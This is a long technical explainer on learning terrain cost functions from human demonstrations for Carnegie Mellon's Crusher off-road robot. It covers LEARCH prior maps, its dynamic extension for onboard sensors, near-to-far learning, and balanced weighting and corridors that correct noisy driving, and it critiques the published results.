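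A prior map helps a vehicle avoid mistakes that its sensors would reveal too late. Ratliff and colleagues show the tracks of two runs between the same points. The robot made several poor decisions and had to backtrack without a prior map, but took a more efficient route when it had one. Prior maps can also be wrong. *Trailblazer* (Viswanath, Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a later neural-network system, gives the example of a dry riverbed that looks like a good path from above but is impassable on the ground.

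### From images to a prior map

The data are satellite or aerial photographs, digital elevation maps, and laser scans from aircraft. Much of this data is free at low resolution, and companies sell sharper versions. For one test site of about 60 square kilometres, the group used satellite imagery at 60-centimetre resolution, which divides the site into roughly 167 million cells.

Engineers wrote programs to turn this material into feature maps, each holding one measurement per cell. For imagery, the measurements included colour class, texture and brightness in several spectral bands. The Carnegie Mellon method, LEARCH, learned how to turn features into costs, but people still designed most of the features. Viswanath and colleagues incorrectly state that the method worked directly on the images and laser scans, without feature maps.

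An expert then draws example routes on an overhead picture of the site. This is fairly intuitive because the expert can see the alternatives on either side of a route. LEARCH adjusts the cost function until Field D*, Crusher's global planner, reproduces the drawn routes as closely as possible, with some allowance for careless drawing. Applying the finished cost function to the whole site produces the prior map.

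Drawing example routes also makes it easy to change what the robot's route planning favors, as with the earlier cost functions for following roads and keeping to the trees. An engineer working by hand would have to design a separate cost function for each preference. The National Robotics Engineering Center mentions a military use, in which Crusher's mission planner could learn from human examples of routes that stay out of sight and then plan concealed routes on new terrain.

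The group often wanted several prior maps of the same site, made from different combinations of data, to find out how useful each source was. Tuning by hand meant adjusting a separate cost function for every combination, but LEARCH could learn all of them from one set of paths drawn for that site. The team still had to draw new paths for each site, so LEARCH shortened the human work but did not learn one cost function for all terrain.

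### The engineered maps

The hand-engineered alternative reduced the same feature maps to terrain classes, and an engineer chose a cost for each class. In *Terrain Classification from Aerial Data to Support Ground Vehicle Navigation*, Sofman, Bagnell and colleagues (2006) designed features that let a classifier trained on a small set of labels classify a much larger map. They used context to reduce its errors and adapted the resulting maps to a particular vehicle's capabilities.

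Most of Crusher's prior maps in 2005 and 2006 came from the system that Silver and colleagues described in 2006, which used terrain classes of this kind. The baseline for the learned maps was therefore a system that the team relied on in the field.

The main drawback of tuning costs by hand was the labour. Silver and colleagues estimate that classifying the terrain and tuning the costs took one to two days before each Crusher test, while drawing example paths took one to two hours. Neither figure includes the work of turning raw data into feature maps, which both methods require. Ratliff and colleagues put the manual work at several days per site, because engineers had to handle varied data and validate the results.

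### Tests on paths kept out of training

The group first tested LEARCH on a problem with a known answer. They picked an arbitrary cost function, applied it to the overhead features of one area, and had a planner compute the best paths between random pairs of points. They trained LEARCH on some of these paths and tested it on a large separate set. Test performance kept improving as they added training paths, but the gains shrank because later paths partly repeated the constraints from earlier ones.

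These conditions were ideal because a planner had produced every path from a single cost function, which guaranteed that at least one cost function could explain them all. There may be no such function for paths drawn by people. When Silver and colleagues repeated the experiment with paths drawn by experts, performance again improved with more examples, but it now depended heavily on how the algorithm weighted its corrections.

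For this experiment they used the cost ratio, which is the cost of the person's path divided by the cost of the planned path on the same map. The ratio is 1 when the person took a lowest-cost path, and higher otherwise. Unlike the difference between the two costs, the ratio doesn't depend on the overall scale of the costs.

The comparisons with engineered maps used validation loss instead, so that the scores show how closely the planned routes followed the person's. The loss of a planned path *P* is the average, over the cells *x* on the path, of

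1 − exp(−*d*(*x*)²/σ²),

where *d*(*x*) is the distance from the cell to the nearest point on the person's path and σ sets the scale. A cell on the person's path has a loss of 0, and a distant one has a loss close to 1. If σ were 10 metres, for example, a cell 5 metres away would have a loss of 0.22, and a cell 20 metres away would have a loss of 0.98.

The average loss doesn't show how the two paths differ. With the same σ, a loss of 0.43 could mean that the planned path ran about 7.5 metres to one side of the person's path the whole way, or that it matched the person's path exactly for 57% of the route and was far from it for the rest. The losses are useful for comparing maps of the same site, but they don't translate directly into metres or driving quality.

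The larger comparison used the 60-square-kilometre site, for which the team already had an engineered map from earlier Crusher operations. A team member not directly involved in developing the overhead costs drew the test paths. Ratliff and colleagues report an average validation loss of 0.675 for the engineered map and 0.551 for the learned one.

Silver and colleagues describe the same comparison as a 23% lower loss, but their two published losses show that the learned map's loss was 18% lower. They probably divided the difference, 0.124, by the learned map's loss, which gives how much higher the engineered map's loss was (23%).

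The measure suits LEARCH, which trains a cost function to reproduce human paths. The engineers who made the other map tried to produce sensible costs without fitting them to human-drawn paths. An outsider with no stake in either map drew the test paths, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

A loss of 0.551 is also far from zero, meaning that even with the learned map, the planner often chose different ground from the person. Some of that disagreement may be harmless, because a large site can have two good routes between the same points, and the loss penalises the planner as heavily for taking the other good route as for taking a bad one.

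### Twelve minutes against an hour

Silver and colleagues also timed both methods on a site of two square kilometres. An expert spent 40 minutes preparing the terrain classification and another 20 tuning the costs. Drawing the example paths took 12 minutes. The learned map had a validation loss of 0.43, which was 23% lower than the engineered map's 0.56.

The engineered map's loss may have been higher because the engineer chose poor costs for the classes, or because the classifier discarded information that no choice of costs could recover. To separate these explanations, Silver and colleagues trained LEARCH on the same drawn paths but gave it only the classifier's output. LEARCH then had the same information as the engineer and a problem with just five dimensions to solve. The loss was 0.52. This version still needs the classifier, so its human time in the table is 40 minutes for classification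 plus 12 for drawing.

| Input to the cost function | Who or what set the costs | Human time | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain classes | Engineer | 60 minutes | 0.56 |
| Terrain classes | LEARCH | 52 minutes | 0.52 |
| All features | LEARCH | 12 minutes | 0.43 |

Replacing the engineer's costs with learned ones lowered the loss by 0.04, and replacing the classes with the full set of features lowered it by another 0.09. On this site, roughly a third of the engineered map's disadvantage came from poor weighting and two thirds from information lost in classification. Classification was meant to make the engineer's job manageable, but it took 40 of the 60 minutes.

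That split comes from one small site, and the engineer spent only 20 minutes on tuning. The team normally spent a day or two on classification and tuning. A longer session might have closed some or all of the 0.04 gap, but it could not have recovered distinctions that the classifier had already removed. A classifier with more classes would have kept more of them, but someone would have had to label more terrain and choose more costs.

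### Driving the same course with different maps

Matching a drawn path is only an indirect measure of driving well. It also tests only the initial plan, whereas a real vehicle replans whenever its sensors find something unexpected, and the prior map then influences which detour it takes. Silver and colleagues therefore had Crusher drive each of two courses twice, once with a learned prior map and once with an engineered one, with nothing else changed. The courses were at different sites and were driven several months apart. Crusher also drove the second course with no prior map.

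The costs in the table come from Crusher's onboard perception system, which scored the ground the vehicle crossed. They have no physical unit. The cost per kilometre is the total cost divided by the distance.

| Run | Distance (km) | Average speed (m/s) | Total cost | Cost per km | Maximum cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course 1, learned map | 6.63 | 2.59 | 11,108 | 1,675 | 23.6 |
| Course 1, engineered map | 6.49 | 2.38 | 14,385 | 2,216 | 264.5 |
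| Course 2, learned map | 6.01 | 2.32 | 17,942 | 2,985 | 100.2 |
| Course 2, engineered map | 5.81 | 2.23 | 21,220 | 3,652 | 517.9 |
| Course 2, no prior map | 6.19 | 1.65 | 26,693 | 4,312 | 224.9 |

With the learned map, Crusher drove 2% farther on the first course and 3% farther on the second, but over easier ground. Cost per kilometre was 24% and 18% lower, respectively. Silver and colleagues compare average costs because a unit of cost may not mean the same thing in the learned map as in the onboard system. Long detours over easy ground can also lower the average, but they don't explain the drop here because the total cost fell too, by 23% and 15%.

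Crusher also drove faster with the learned maps, by 9% on the first course and 4% on the second. Ratliff and colleagues take the higher speed as a sign of more favourable terrain. Dividing distance by speed gives about 43 minutes for the first course with the learned map and 45 with the engineered one. On the second course, both runs took about 43 minutes because the longer route with the learned map offset the higher speed.

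The run without a prior map took about 63 minutes, so having a prior map affected speed far more than how the team had made it. But cost per kilometre fell by about as much with each step, by 660 from no map to the engineered map and by another 667 from the engineered map to the learned one.

The largest differences are in the maximum cost, which was 11 times higher with the engineered map on the first course and five times higher on the second. The maximum is important because one bad obstacle can end a mission, but it depends on a single point, so chance can change it a great deal. On the second course, the run with the engineered map had a higher maximum than the run with no prior map, even though it was better on every other measure.

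### How much the field runs prove

Two courses with one run per map are very little evidence, and without repeated runs there is no direct measure of how much the results vary between identical runs. To increase the sample size, Silver and colleagues treated each stretch between two waypoints as an independent trial and combined both courses. On that basis, the improvement in average cost is statistically significant at the 5% level. The improvement in average speed is significant only at the 10% level, which many researchers would not count as significant.

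Waypoints in Crusher's field tests were usually 200 to 1,000 metres apart, so the two courses together probably had between 12 and 60 stretches. These stretches weren't independent, because neighbouring ones share the same type of terrain and the vehicle starts each one where it finished the last. If the map assigns the wrong cost to one kind of bush, the error will recur on every stretch where that bush grows. The uncertainty is therefore larger than the significance levels indicate.

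The other weakness is that the score comes from the onboard cost function, which engineers had tuned by hand, the practice the group was trying to replace. Ratliff and colleagues use it as an estimate of the true risk. They point out that engineers had developed the perception system over several years, that it could keep Crusher safe even without overhead data, and that its data had a far higher resolution than any satellite image. Silver and colleagues add that the cost function had produced good autonomous driving in many earlier experiments.

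There are good reasons to compare prior maps by this score. The onboard system scored terrain from close up, using data that neither prior map contained, and LEARCH had not trained on its costs. If the score was biased, it more likely favoured the engineered map, since people from the same project had chosen both that map's costs and the onboard costs by hand. Crusher also used the onboard costs for its local decisions in every run, so it was already avoiding high-cost ground nearby. The differences in total cost should therefore mostly reflect where each prior map led it.

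The score still can't show whether Crusher was safer. If the onboard cost function exaggerated the danger of tall grass, for example, any prior map that avoided grass would score better, even if the detours weren't useful. Counting how often a person had to step in would have been a more direct test. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026) uses that measure for a newer system, which learns from driven routes, satellite images and aerial laser scans. In tests on a smaller robot, the system's long-range planner reduced operator interventions by 85% compared with a short-range planner. That is closer to comparing Crusher's runs with and without a prior map than to comparing its runs with learned and engineered maps.

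### From small trials to the default

The group first tried a learned prior map in smaller field tests in 2006. In 2007 and 2008, LEARCH became the default way to make prior maps for Crusher. The tests used many sites across the continental United States. Each site covered tens to hundreds of square kilometres, and the courses were up to 20 kilometres long.

The published totals for this driving differ because they come from different dates and versions. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz reported more than 150 kilometres in the conference proceedings abstract of *High Performance Outdoor Navigation from Overhead Data using Imitation Learning* (June 2008). In a slightly different abstract on the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's web page for the same paper, they gave more than 300 kilometres, most likely because they updated the total as testing went on. In 2009, Ratliff and colleagues reported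 more than 600 kilometres of autonomous driving monitored by the programme's sponsor, plus hundreds of kilometres of other field tests. Silver and colleagues repeated that total in 2010.

The 600 kilometres of driving are good evidence that learned prior maps were reliable enough for regular use on a six-tonne vehicle, over terrain that varied widely between sites. They don't add to the evidence that learned maps were better than engineered ones, because Crusher used both kinds of map only on the two paired courses.

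## Learning costs from onboard sensors that see only part of the terrain

A prior map can guide a vehicle around a wood, but it is too coarse to help it avoid a particular stump. Crusher relied on its onboard sensors for that, and the Carnegie Mellon group next set out to learn the cost function used to interpret their data. The original LEARCH could not do this because it needs every cell's features to be known and fixed, as they are in overhead data.

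At any moment, most of the route is beyond the range of the robot's onboard sensors. *Perceptual Interpretation for Autonomous Navigation through Dynamic Imitation Learning* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2011) describes a perception system with six lidar scanners and four sets of cameras that covered the ground out to 20 metres, only 1% to 10% of the distance from one waypoint to the next.

The features of a cell also change as the vehicle moves. A bush 18 metres away may return only a few laser points and appear sparse, but the same bush appears dense from five metres. Moving objects, changes in light and weather, and sensor noise can also alter the features.

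One way around this would be to train on a single map that combines all the data from a drive, but a cost function trained that way might do badly with the partial, noisy features the robot has when it chooses a path. The combined map would contain close-up views of ground that the robot has to judge from a distance when it drives itself.

### Turning one drive into many examples

The group's extension, dynamic LEARCH, cuts each recorded drive into time steps. For each step, the program replays the sensor log from the start of the drive up to that moment to recreate the features the robot would have had. It uses the rest of the drive, from the vehicle's current position to the goal, as the demonstration. With one step per second, a ten-minute drive would give 600 examples that share a goal but have different starting points and features.

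The program prepares these examples once, because they don't depend on the cost function. Training then follows the usual LEARCH loop, except that the program plans a path for each time step and fits one regressor to the visitation counts from all time steps.

In symbols, let *E*ₜ be the part of the demonstration that remains at time *t*, and let *F*ₓ(*t*) be the feature vector of cell *x* according to the data up to that time. If the sensors covered the whole route, the program would minimise

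*O*(*C*) = Σ over *t* of { *C*(*E*ₜ) − min over *P* of [*C*(*P*) − *L*ₜ(*P*)] },

plus a penalty on complicated cost functions. This is the earlier shortfall, added up over time. The features, the demonstration and the loss all depend on *t*, but the cost function *C* does not. The same function therefore has to reproduce the driver's choices at every step. If the driver starts to steer around a bush while it is still 18 metres away, the function has to assign a fairly high cost to the bush's sparse, distant appearance as well as to its dense appearance up close.

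### Accounting for unseen terrain

The sensors don't cover the whole route, so the planner needs another source of costs for the rest. At each time step, Dynamic LEARCH divides the cells into visible and unseen. A cell is visible if its cost at that moment comes from the function being learned. On Crusher, a cell was visible only if it was within sensor range and the sensors had observed it, so a hollow behind a ridge could be unseen even eight metres away.

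Unseen cells get their costs from a separate function *D*, which stays fixed during training. It can be a prior map, an extrapolation from terrain the robot has recently crossed, or simply a constant. The total cost of a path at time *t* is then

*M*ₜ(*P*) = Σ *C*(*F*ₓ(*t*)) over the visible cells on *P* + Σ *D*(*x*) over the unseen cells on *P*,

and the objective, again with a penalty on complexity, becomes

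*O*(*C*) = Σ over *t* of { *M*ₜ(*E*ₜ) − min over *P* of [*M*ₜ(*P*) − *L*ₜ(*P*)] }.

The loss *L*ₜ now counts only visible cells, so the program requires no margin over paths that differ from the demonstration only in cells that are not visible.

A small change in *C* has no effect on *D*, so the unseen cells contribute nothing to the gradient (the slope of the objective with respect to *C*). The update for a feature vector *F* is

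*U*(*F*) = Σ over *t* of (visits by the planned path to visible cells with features *F* − visits by the demonstration to visible cells with features *F*).

The unseen cells still affect which path has the lowest total cost, and therefore which visible cells the planned path crosses. Suppose that a vehicle can leave the visible area on the left, over 20 metres of grass, or on the right, through 20 metres of bushes. The goal is 150 metres from the left exit and 130 metres from the right one, and the driver goes left. If grass costs 1 per metre, bushes cost *b* and unseen ground costs *D* = 1, the left route costs 170 and the right route costs 20*b* + 130. The driver's choice then implies that *b* is more than 2. If *D* is 3, the totals are 470 and 20*b* + 390, and *b* must be more than 4. The same drive implies different costs for bushes because the extra 20 metres of unseen ground on the left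 route cost 20 when *D* is 1 and 60 when *D* is 3.

For this reason, Silver and colleagues describe the learned function as reproducing the driver's behaviour with a particular *D* and a particular planner. The absolute size of the learned costs now matters as well as their ratios. When *D* is fixed, doubling *C* alone raises the cost of visible ground relative to unseen ground, and the planner will leave the visible area sooner. If engineers later replace a constant *D* with a prior map, they may need to train *C* again.

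### When the driver runs into a dead end

The ideal training example at each time step would be the path the driver intended to take at that moment, but the log contains only the path the driver went on to take. This difference didn't matter with overhead maps, because experts drew their routes with the whole map in front of them. On the ground, a driver who sees something unexpected changes the plan, so the recorded path combines parts of several plans.

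This misleads the algorithm when, for example, the driver meets a dead end. Suppose the goal is 100 metres straight ahead over open grass, and the vehicle's sensors reach 20 metres. The driver heads straight for the goal until, after 10 metres, the back wall of a dead end comes into view. The driver then turns sharply left to go around it.

At the start of this drive, everything in view is grass, and the driver almost certainly intended to go straight on. But the program uses the recorded path as its example, and that path goes forward for 10 metres and then turns left for no visible reason. It crosses about 27 metres of visible grass and then at least 92 metres of unseen ground. The straight path crosses 20 metres of visible grass and 80 metres of unseen ground. If unseen ground has a constant cost, the recorded path costs more over both the grass and the unseen ground, so no positive cost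 for grass can make the planner choose it.

LEARCH still adjusts costs to match the demonstration. The demonstration crosses more grass than the planned path does, so LEARCH lowers the cost of grass, and does so again in the next round, regardless of how good grass is to drive on.

Once the wall is in view, the same recorded path becomes a good example. The features now include a tall obstacle ahead, and the driver's turn shows that going around it is worth the extra distance. Silver and colleagues illustrate this by plotting two consecutive steps from a real drive over a map of obstacle heights, where the path makes sense only at the second step.

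Only some of the time steps in such a drive are misleading. If the driver had been going straight for a long time, the misleading steps in this example are those from the last 20 metres before the turn, when the turn was within sensor range but the wall was not. Before that, the turn was also out of range, so the visible part of the recorded path ran straight, as the driver intended.

The group could have avoided the problem by recording the driver's current plan at every moment, but judged that this would make data collection extremely tedious and expensive. Instead, they used the recorded path as an approximation and removed the worst time steps with an outlier filter.

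### When the driver knows more than the robot

A driver may also know things about the site that the robot doesn't, such as where a track runs through a wood. The driver's path can then look irrational under *D*, the robot's costs for unseen ground. This can also happen if the driver and the robot have the same map but interpret it differently.

Suppose a wood lies beyond the 20 metres of grass in view. The prior map assigns the wood a cost of 10 per metre and open ground a cost of 1, and it doesn't show the track through the wood. The driver crosses the grass and takes the track for 50 metres, which costs 500 on the robot's map. The planner also crosses 20 metres of grass, but then goes around the wood over 90 metres of open ground, which costs 90. The demonstration therefore costs 410 more than the planned path. Both paths cross the same amount of visible grass, so changing the cost of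 grass can't reduce this difference.

The group fixes this by replanning the unseen part of the demonstrated path. In each round, the program looks for the lowest-cost path to the goal that stays on the driver's path, or within a narrow corridor around it, while crossing visible ground. Outside the visible area, the path can go anywhere. In this example, the new path would follow the driver across the grass and then go around the wood. If that takes 95 metres from the point where the driver left the visible area, the difference in cost falls from 410 to 5.

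Replanning changes the objective value more than it changes the gradient, since unseen cells never contribute to the gradient. The program uses the objective value to decide when linear steps have stopped helping and it needs a new tree feature. The filter for bad time steps also uses each time step's contribution to that value. Without replanning, a good example of driving over grass could look like an outlier because of a track that the robot didn't know about.

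Silver and colleagues conclude that replanning makes the example consistent with the robot's view of unseen terrain. But it doesn't remove every effect of the driver's knowledge. If the driver had gone through visible bushes to reach the track, ignoring open grass beside them, the bushes would still be part of the example. LEARCH would tend to lower their cost, because nothing in the robot's data explains why the driver went through them. Replanning can't fix the dead end either, because the misleading turn is on visible ground.

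### Three kilometres of driving

Crusher's safety operators collected the training set by driving the vehicle by remote control through series of waypoints. Three operators drove at various times over several months, in different places and weather. The final set covered just under three kilometres and less than an hour of driving, and took a few hours of human time in total to collect.

Silver and colleagues explain that each drive imposes many constraints, so a vehicle that had to cope with terrain across the United States could learn from what seems very little driving. By their count, three kilometres provided hundreds of thousands of examples of cells to cross and millions of examples of cells that the driver avoided.

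There are far more examples than cells on the driven paths, because the same ground appears in many time steps. If cells were 20 centimetres wide, three kilometres of path would cross about 15,000 of them. A time step every metre would give 3,000 steps. If about 100 cells of the path ahead were visible at each step, there would be about 300,000 examples.

These examples are far from independent. Twenty views of one bush show a lot about how a bush's features change with distance, which the cost function needs to learn, but little about other kinds of bush. The cost function's simplicity probably also helped, because a function with thousands of parameters would have needed much more data. The strongest evidence that the set was large enough is that Crusher later drove nearly 40 kilometres with a cost function learned from it, about as well as with the hand-tuned one.

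A small training set can still leave out whole types of terrain. The hand-tuned function had the same weakness, and much of its upkeep involved adjusting it for combinations of features that first appeared at a new test site, without making it worse at the old ones. With LEARCH, someone still had to notice that the robot was driving badly in the new terrain, but according to Silver and colleagues, the team then needed only to record a few more minutes of driving there and train again.

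### Reusing old drives

The team recorded the raw camera and lidar data from each drive, rather than the features that the perception software computed at the time. Dynamic LEARCH needs the raw data to recreate the information the robot had at each time step. The recordings also let the team train a new cost function on the old drives whenever the perception software changed. The operators' choices of where to drive remained valid because the terrain was the same.

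A new type of sensor would require new drives, because the recordings contain only what the original sensors collected. The recordings also show the terrain only from the driver's path. LEARCH can plan an alternative path from any point on the drive, but the recordings don't include what the sensors would have detected farther along it. Every time step starts from a position that a human driver chose, so the training set has no examples of recovering from a position that only the robot would have reached.

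### Extending the costs to 60 metres

Crusher had two onboard perception systems. The local system produced high-resolution costs out to 20 metres, and the far-range system produced medium-resolution costs from 20 to 60 metres. The group used LEARCH only for the local system. The far-range system learned its costs from the local one while the vehicle drove, a technique called near-to-far learning.

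The far-range system can learn without manual labels because the vehicle often sees the same patch of ground twice. When a patch is 50 metres away, the far-range system stores its features. If the vehicle later comes within 20 metres of the patch, the local system assigns it a cost. The stored features and the new cost form a training example, and from many such examples the far-range system learns to predict the cost the local system would assign to distant ground.

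Sofman, Ratliff and colleagues (2006) introduced the method in *Improving Robot Navigation Through Self-Supervised Online Learning* and first applied it to overhead images. Features from such images can be very informative at one site and misleading at the next, so a fixed rule for interpreting them tends to fail in new places. Onboard features generalise more reliably but cover only the ground near the vehicle. During the drive, the robot used the onboard costs to learn how to interpret the overhead images of that site, and it could then predict costs over large areas it had not visited. The program could also detect when the overhead data and the vehicle's estimated position were misaligned.

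With this arrangement, Crusher's operators had to teach only one onboard cost function. When the team replaced the hand-tuned local function with a learned one, the far-range system adapted to it automatically. The two systems also tended to assign similar costs to the same terrain, which reduced the risk of a false jump in cost at the 20-metre boundary.

The drawback is that near-to-far learning treats the local costs as correct. If the local function exaggerates the cost of tall grass, the far-range system will learn to do the same, and Crusher will start avoiding tall grass from 60 metres away instead of 20. More driving can't correct the error, because the local system will keep producing the same exaggerated costs for the far-range system to learn from.

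Later robots use similar methods to adapt quickly to new places. In *Wild visual navigation*, Mattamala, Frey and colleagues (2025) tested a system in forests, parks and grassland. It learned to pick out traversable terrain in less than five minutes of training on site.

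## Correcting for noisy and inconsistent drivers

Maximum margin planning assumes that, for each demonstration, some cost function would make the planner choose the same path. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that human driving often violates this assumption. People wander slightly, have different preferences, and sometimes drive badly. The slack term lets training continue when demonstrations conflict, but poor examples still make the learned costs worse, much as wrong labels degrade a classifier.

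Having an expert clean up the recordings by hand would use up some of the time that learning was meant to save. The expert might also miss some errors, since someone who couldn't avoid small errors while driving may be no better at spotting them afterwards. Deleting every imperfect demonstration would remove much of the training data, including paths that still contain useful information. The group therefore changed how LEARCH weights its corrections, which path it learns from, and which time steps it uses.

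### Paths that are too long for any cost function

Suppose a driver crosses a field of uniform grass and swings wide around a boulder. The driver's path covers 12 cells of grass, and the planner's path covers 10. The driver's path costs 20% more at any positive cost per cell, so the planner will never choose it. Silver and colleagues call this an unachievable example.

LEARCH subtracts the demonstration's visits from the planned path's visits, gets 10 − 12 = −2, and lowers the cost of grass. With a step size of 0.2, the cost falls to 82% of its previous value. Neither path changes length, so the difference stays at −2 and the cost falls by the same proportion each round. A starting cost of 1 falls to 0.14 after ten rounds and 0.02 after twenty. The two paths would have equal cost only if grass had zero cost, which LEARCH doesn't allow.

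The costs of other kinds of ground stay the same. If gravel also started at 1, then after ten rounds seven cells of grass would cost less than one cell of gravel, even though neither path crossed any gravel.

Mild versions of this problem are common. Ratliff and colleagues report that people often produce paths a few per cent longer than necessary. A driver may take a turn too wide, or go left around a large obstacle when going right would have been slightly shorter. The planner's settings can also contribute. Crusher's planner allowed for the vehicle's width by spreading each obstacle's cost over the ground around it. If a driver stays farther away than that allowance, the planner can always find a shorter path closer in.

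More data doesn't average out the driver's errors. On uniform ground the planner takes the shortest path, so errors can only lengthen the driver's path, and each one that does lowers the learned cost of the ground it crosses.

### Balanced weighting

Silver and colleagues introduced a correction in 2008 for overhead data and later used it for onboard data as well. It gives the planned paths and the demonstrations equal total weight. For each feature vector *F*, the program computes

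*B*(*F*) = *U*₊(*F*)/*N*₊ − *U*₋(*F*)/*N*₋.

Here *U*₊(*F*) is the number of visits that the planned paths make to cells with feature vector *F*, and *N*₊ is the total number of visits by the planned paths. *U*₋(*F*) and *N*₋ are the same quantities for the demonstrations. In the grass field, the result is 10/10 − 12/12 = 0, so the cost of grass doesn't change.

The program has to divide before it subtracts. Silver and colleagues' pseudocode doesn't match their formula. It subtracts first and then divides by the number of different feature vectors in each group, which would still give −2 in the grass field.

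Balancing helps most when the long paths would otherwise outweigh information in other demonstrations. Suppose ten drivers each cross 12 cells of grass when 10 would be enough, and an eleventh follows a track for 30 cells to avoid 15 cells of grass. Every cell starts with a cost of 1, so the planner at first crosses the grass in all eleven cases.

| | Grass | Track |
|---|---|---|
| Visits by planned paths | 115 | 0 |
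| Visits by demonstrations | 120 | 30 |
| Ordinary update | 115 − 120 = −5 | 0 − 30 = −30 |
| Balanced update | 115/115 − 120/150 = +0.2 | 0/115 − 30/150 = −0.2 |

In the ordinary update, LEARCH labels both kinds of ground "lower", so a regressor that fits the labels outputs −1 for each. Both costs fall, and the ratio between them stays at 1. The planner would take the track only if grass cost more than twice as much as the track, so it never does. The balanced update raises the cost of grass and lowers the cost of the track. With a step size of 0.2, and leaving out the loss, the ratio reaches 2.2 after two rounds and the planner takes the track.

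Balancing doesn't fully remove the effect of the long paths. Once the planner takes the track, the balanced update for grass is 100/130 − 120/150, or about −0.03, so LEARCH starts lowering the cost of grass again. The ratio therefore stays around 2, where the track is only just the lowest-cost route.

Silver and colleagues show the same effect with three paths on an overhead image. One path cuts across grass less directly than it could. With ordinary weighting, this path lowered the cost of grass so much that the planner could not reproduce one of the other paths. Balanced weighting raised the cost of grass by only about 12%, but that was enough for the planner to reproduce that other path.

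### What the correlation theorem shows

Changing the weights could in principle send training in the wrong direction. Silver and colleagues prove that if you multiply the balanced and ordinary updates for each feature vector and add up the products, the total is positive unless the planned and demonstrated paths cross the same kinds of ground in the same proportions, in which case the balanced update is zero. When the total is positive, a small enough step along the balanced update still improves the original objective. The two updates are similar when the paths cross very different ground, and they differ more as the ground becomes more alike.

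The theorem is strictly true only for a slightly different formula, in which Ratliff and colleagues divide by the square root of the sum of the squared visits instead of by the total. Their proof for that formula is sound, but the proof for totals relies on a relation that is guaranteed only in the exceptional case. Suppose the planned path crosses 2 cells of bushes and 8 of grass, and the demonstration crosses 3 of bushes and 10 of grass. The ordinary update is −1 for bushes and −2 for grass, while the balanced update is −0.03 for bushes and +0.03 for grass. Multiplying the two updates for each terrain and adding the products gives a negative number, about −0.03.

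This gap probably matters little in practice, because it appears when the two paths cross nearly the same mix of ground, and the balanced update is then close to zero. Ratliff and colleagues also found that the two versions performed similarly.

Balancing can also cancel a real preference. The balanced updates add up to zero over all feature vectors, so they can't lower the cost of everything in view at once. This is harmless for a prior map, where only the ratios between costs affect the route, but onboard costs also have to be at the right level relative to the fixed cost of unseen ground.

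Suppose unseen cells cost 1, and a driver crosses 12 cells of visible grass and 80 unseen cells when the planner would cross 10 and 81. The driver's path has the lower total cost if grass costs less than 0.5, so the example is achievable, and ordinary updates would lower the cost of grass until the planner chose that path. But the balanced update is 10/10 − 12/12 = 0, which leaves the cost of grass unchanged.

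### Balanced weighting on simulated, drawn and driven paths

The group compared the two weightings on three types of path. Both weightings performed about equally well on the simulated paths, which were all achievable and consistent with one another. This suggests that balancing does little harm when it isn't needed.

Balanced weighting did significantly better than ordinary weighting on paths that experts drew on overhead maps. Silver and colleagues measured this by the cost ratio, which can favour a map with nearly uniform costs because all paths of reasonable length on it have similar costs. Unachievable examples push ordinary weighting towards such maps, so the cost ratio should, if anything, have favoured ordinary weighting. Ratliff and colleagues also found a lower validation loss with balanced weighting on drawn paths, and validation loss doesn't have this weakness.

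The third test used the operators' drives and Crusher's onboard sensors. Balanced weighting again gave a lower validation loss. The difference between the results on simulated and human paths fits the group's explanation that balanced weighting helps by correcting human error.

### Small errors near obstacles

Balancing deals with paths that are too long overall. A path can also be a good length but run through slightly the wrong cells. Nobody drives a perfect line, so a path a cell or two to one side would often have been a better example.

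Such errors can have a large effect near obstacles. Suppose a planner assigns each cell the average cost of the ground around it, to allow for the width of the vehicle. A driver follows 10 cells of grass beside a wood, close enough that trees fill a fifth of the area averaged for each cell. If grass costs 1 and trees cost *T*, the driver's path costs 10 × (0.8 + 0.2*T*), or 8 + 2*T*. A path slightly farther out is one cell longer but has no trees in the averaged area, so it costs 11. The driver's path has the lower cost only if *T* is below 1.5. One careless pass therefore implies that trees cost at most 1.5 times as much as grass, although the driver never meant to drive into them.

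To correct for this, the group assumed that the best path lies near the demonstration but may not match it exactly. The program draws a corridor of fixed half-width β around the demonstrated path. In each round, it finds the lowest-cost path inside the corridor and uses that path as the example. The ordinary planner can find this path if the program blocks every cell outside the corridor. In the example above, the new path would move away from the trees once their cost exceeded 1.5, and their cost could then keep rising.

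The objective becomes

*O*(*C*) = min over *P* in *N*(*E*) of *C*(*P*) − min over *P* of [*C*(*P*) − *L*(*P*)],

plus the usual penalty on complexity. *N*(*E*) is the set of paths on which every cell lies within β of some cell on the demonstration *E*. The only change is in the first term, which used to be *C*(*E*), the cost of the demonstration itself. For onboard data, the corridor applies only to visible ground, since the program already replans the unseen part freely.

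Silver and colleagues tested this on a scene where two of the demonstrated paths ran slightly too close to trees. Without the corridor, the cost of trees stayed too low for the planner to reproduce one of these paths. With the corridor, the average cost of trees was three times as high. This is a much larger change than the 12% from balancing in the grass example, but each figure comes from a single scene.

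### Why the objective is no longer convex

With a corridor, the objective is no longer convex, so training can get stuck in a local minimum. The cost of one fixed path is linear in the terrain costs, and adding a linear function to a convex one keeps it convex. A corridor replaces that cost with the lowest cost among several paths, which isn't linear, so the objective can lose its convexity.

Suppose a corridor contains a rock. A path can cross the rock and 9 cells of grass, or go around the rock over 11 cells of grass. If grass costs 1 per cell and the rock costs *r*, the minimum path cost is 9 + *r* until *r* reaches 2, and 11 after that. This minimum rises and then levels off, so it is a concave function of *r*. Adding it to the rest of the objective can create extra local minima, so the result of training can depend on the starting costs.

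Suppose the driver in this case went around the rock. Every cell starts with a cost of 1, so the lowest-cost path inside the corridor goes straight over the rock, and the program uses that path as its example instead of the driver's detour. If the planner's path also goes over the rock, the visits cancel and the cost of the rock never rises.

Other demonstrations can restore the detour around the rock. If a driver elsewhere goes around a similar rock in a detour wider than the corridor, LEARCH raises the cost of rocks. In the next round, the lowest-cost path in the first corridor may then go around the rock, as the driver did. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that a single example can lead to a poor result, but they found that using several examples neutralised the problem in practice. Ratliff and colleagues similarly found that every solution was satisfactory once they used more than a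 few examples. This evidence comes from the group's own data sets and doesn't guarantee the same result elsewhere.

### How wide the corridor should be

A wider corridor corrects larger errors but also discards more of the driver's choices. If the corridor covered the whole map, the first term of the objective would be the cost of the planner's best path, and the demonstration would affect training only through the loss.

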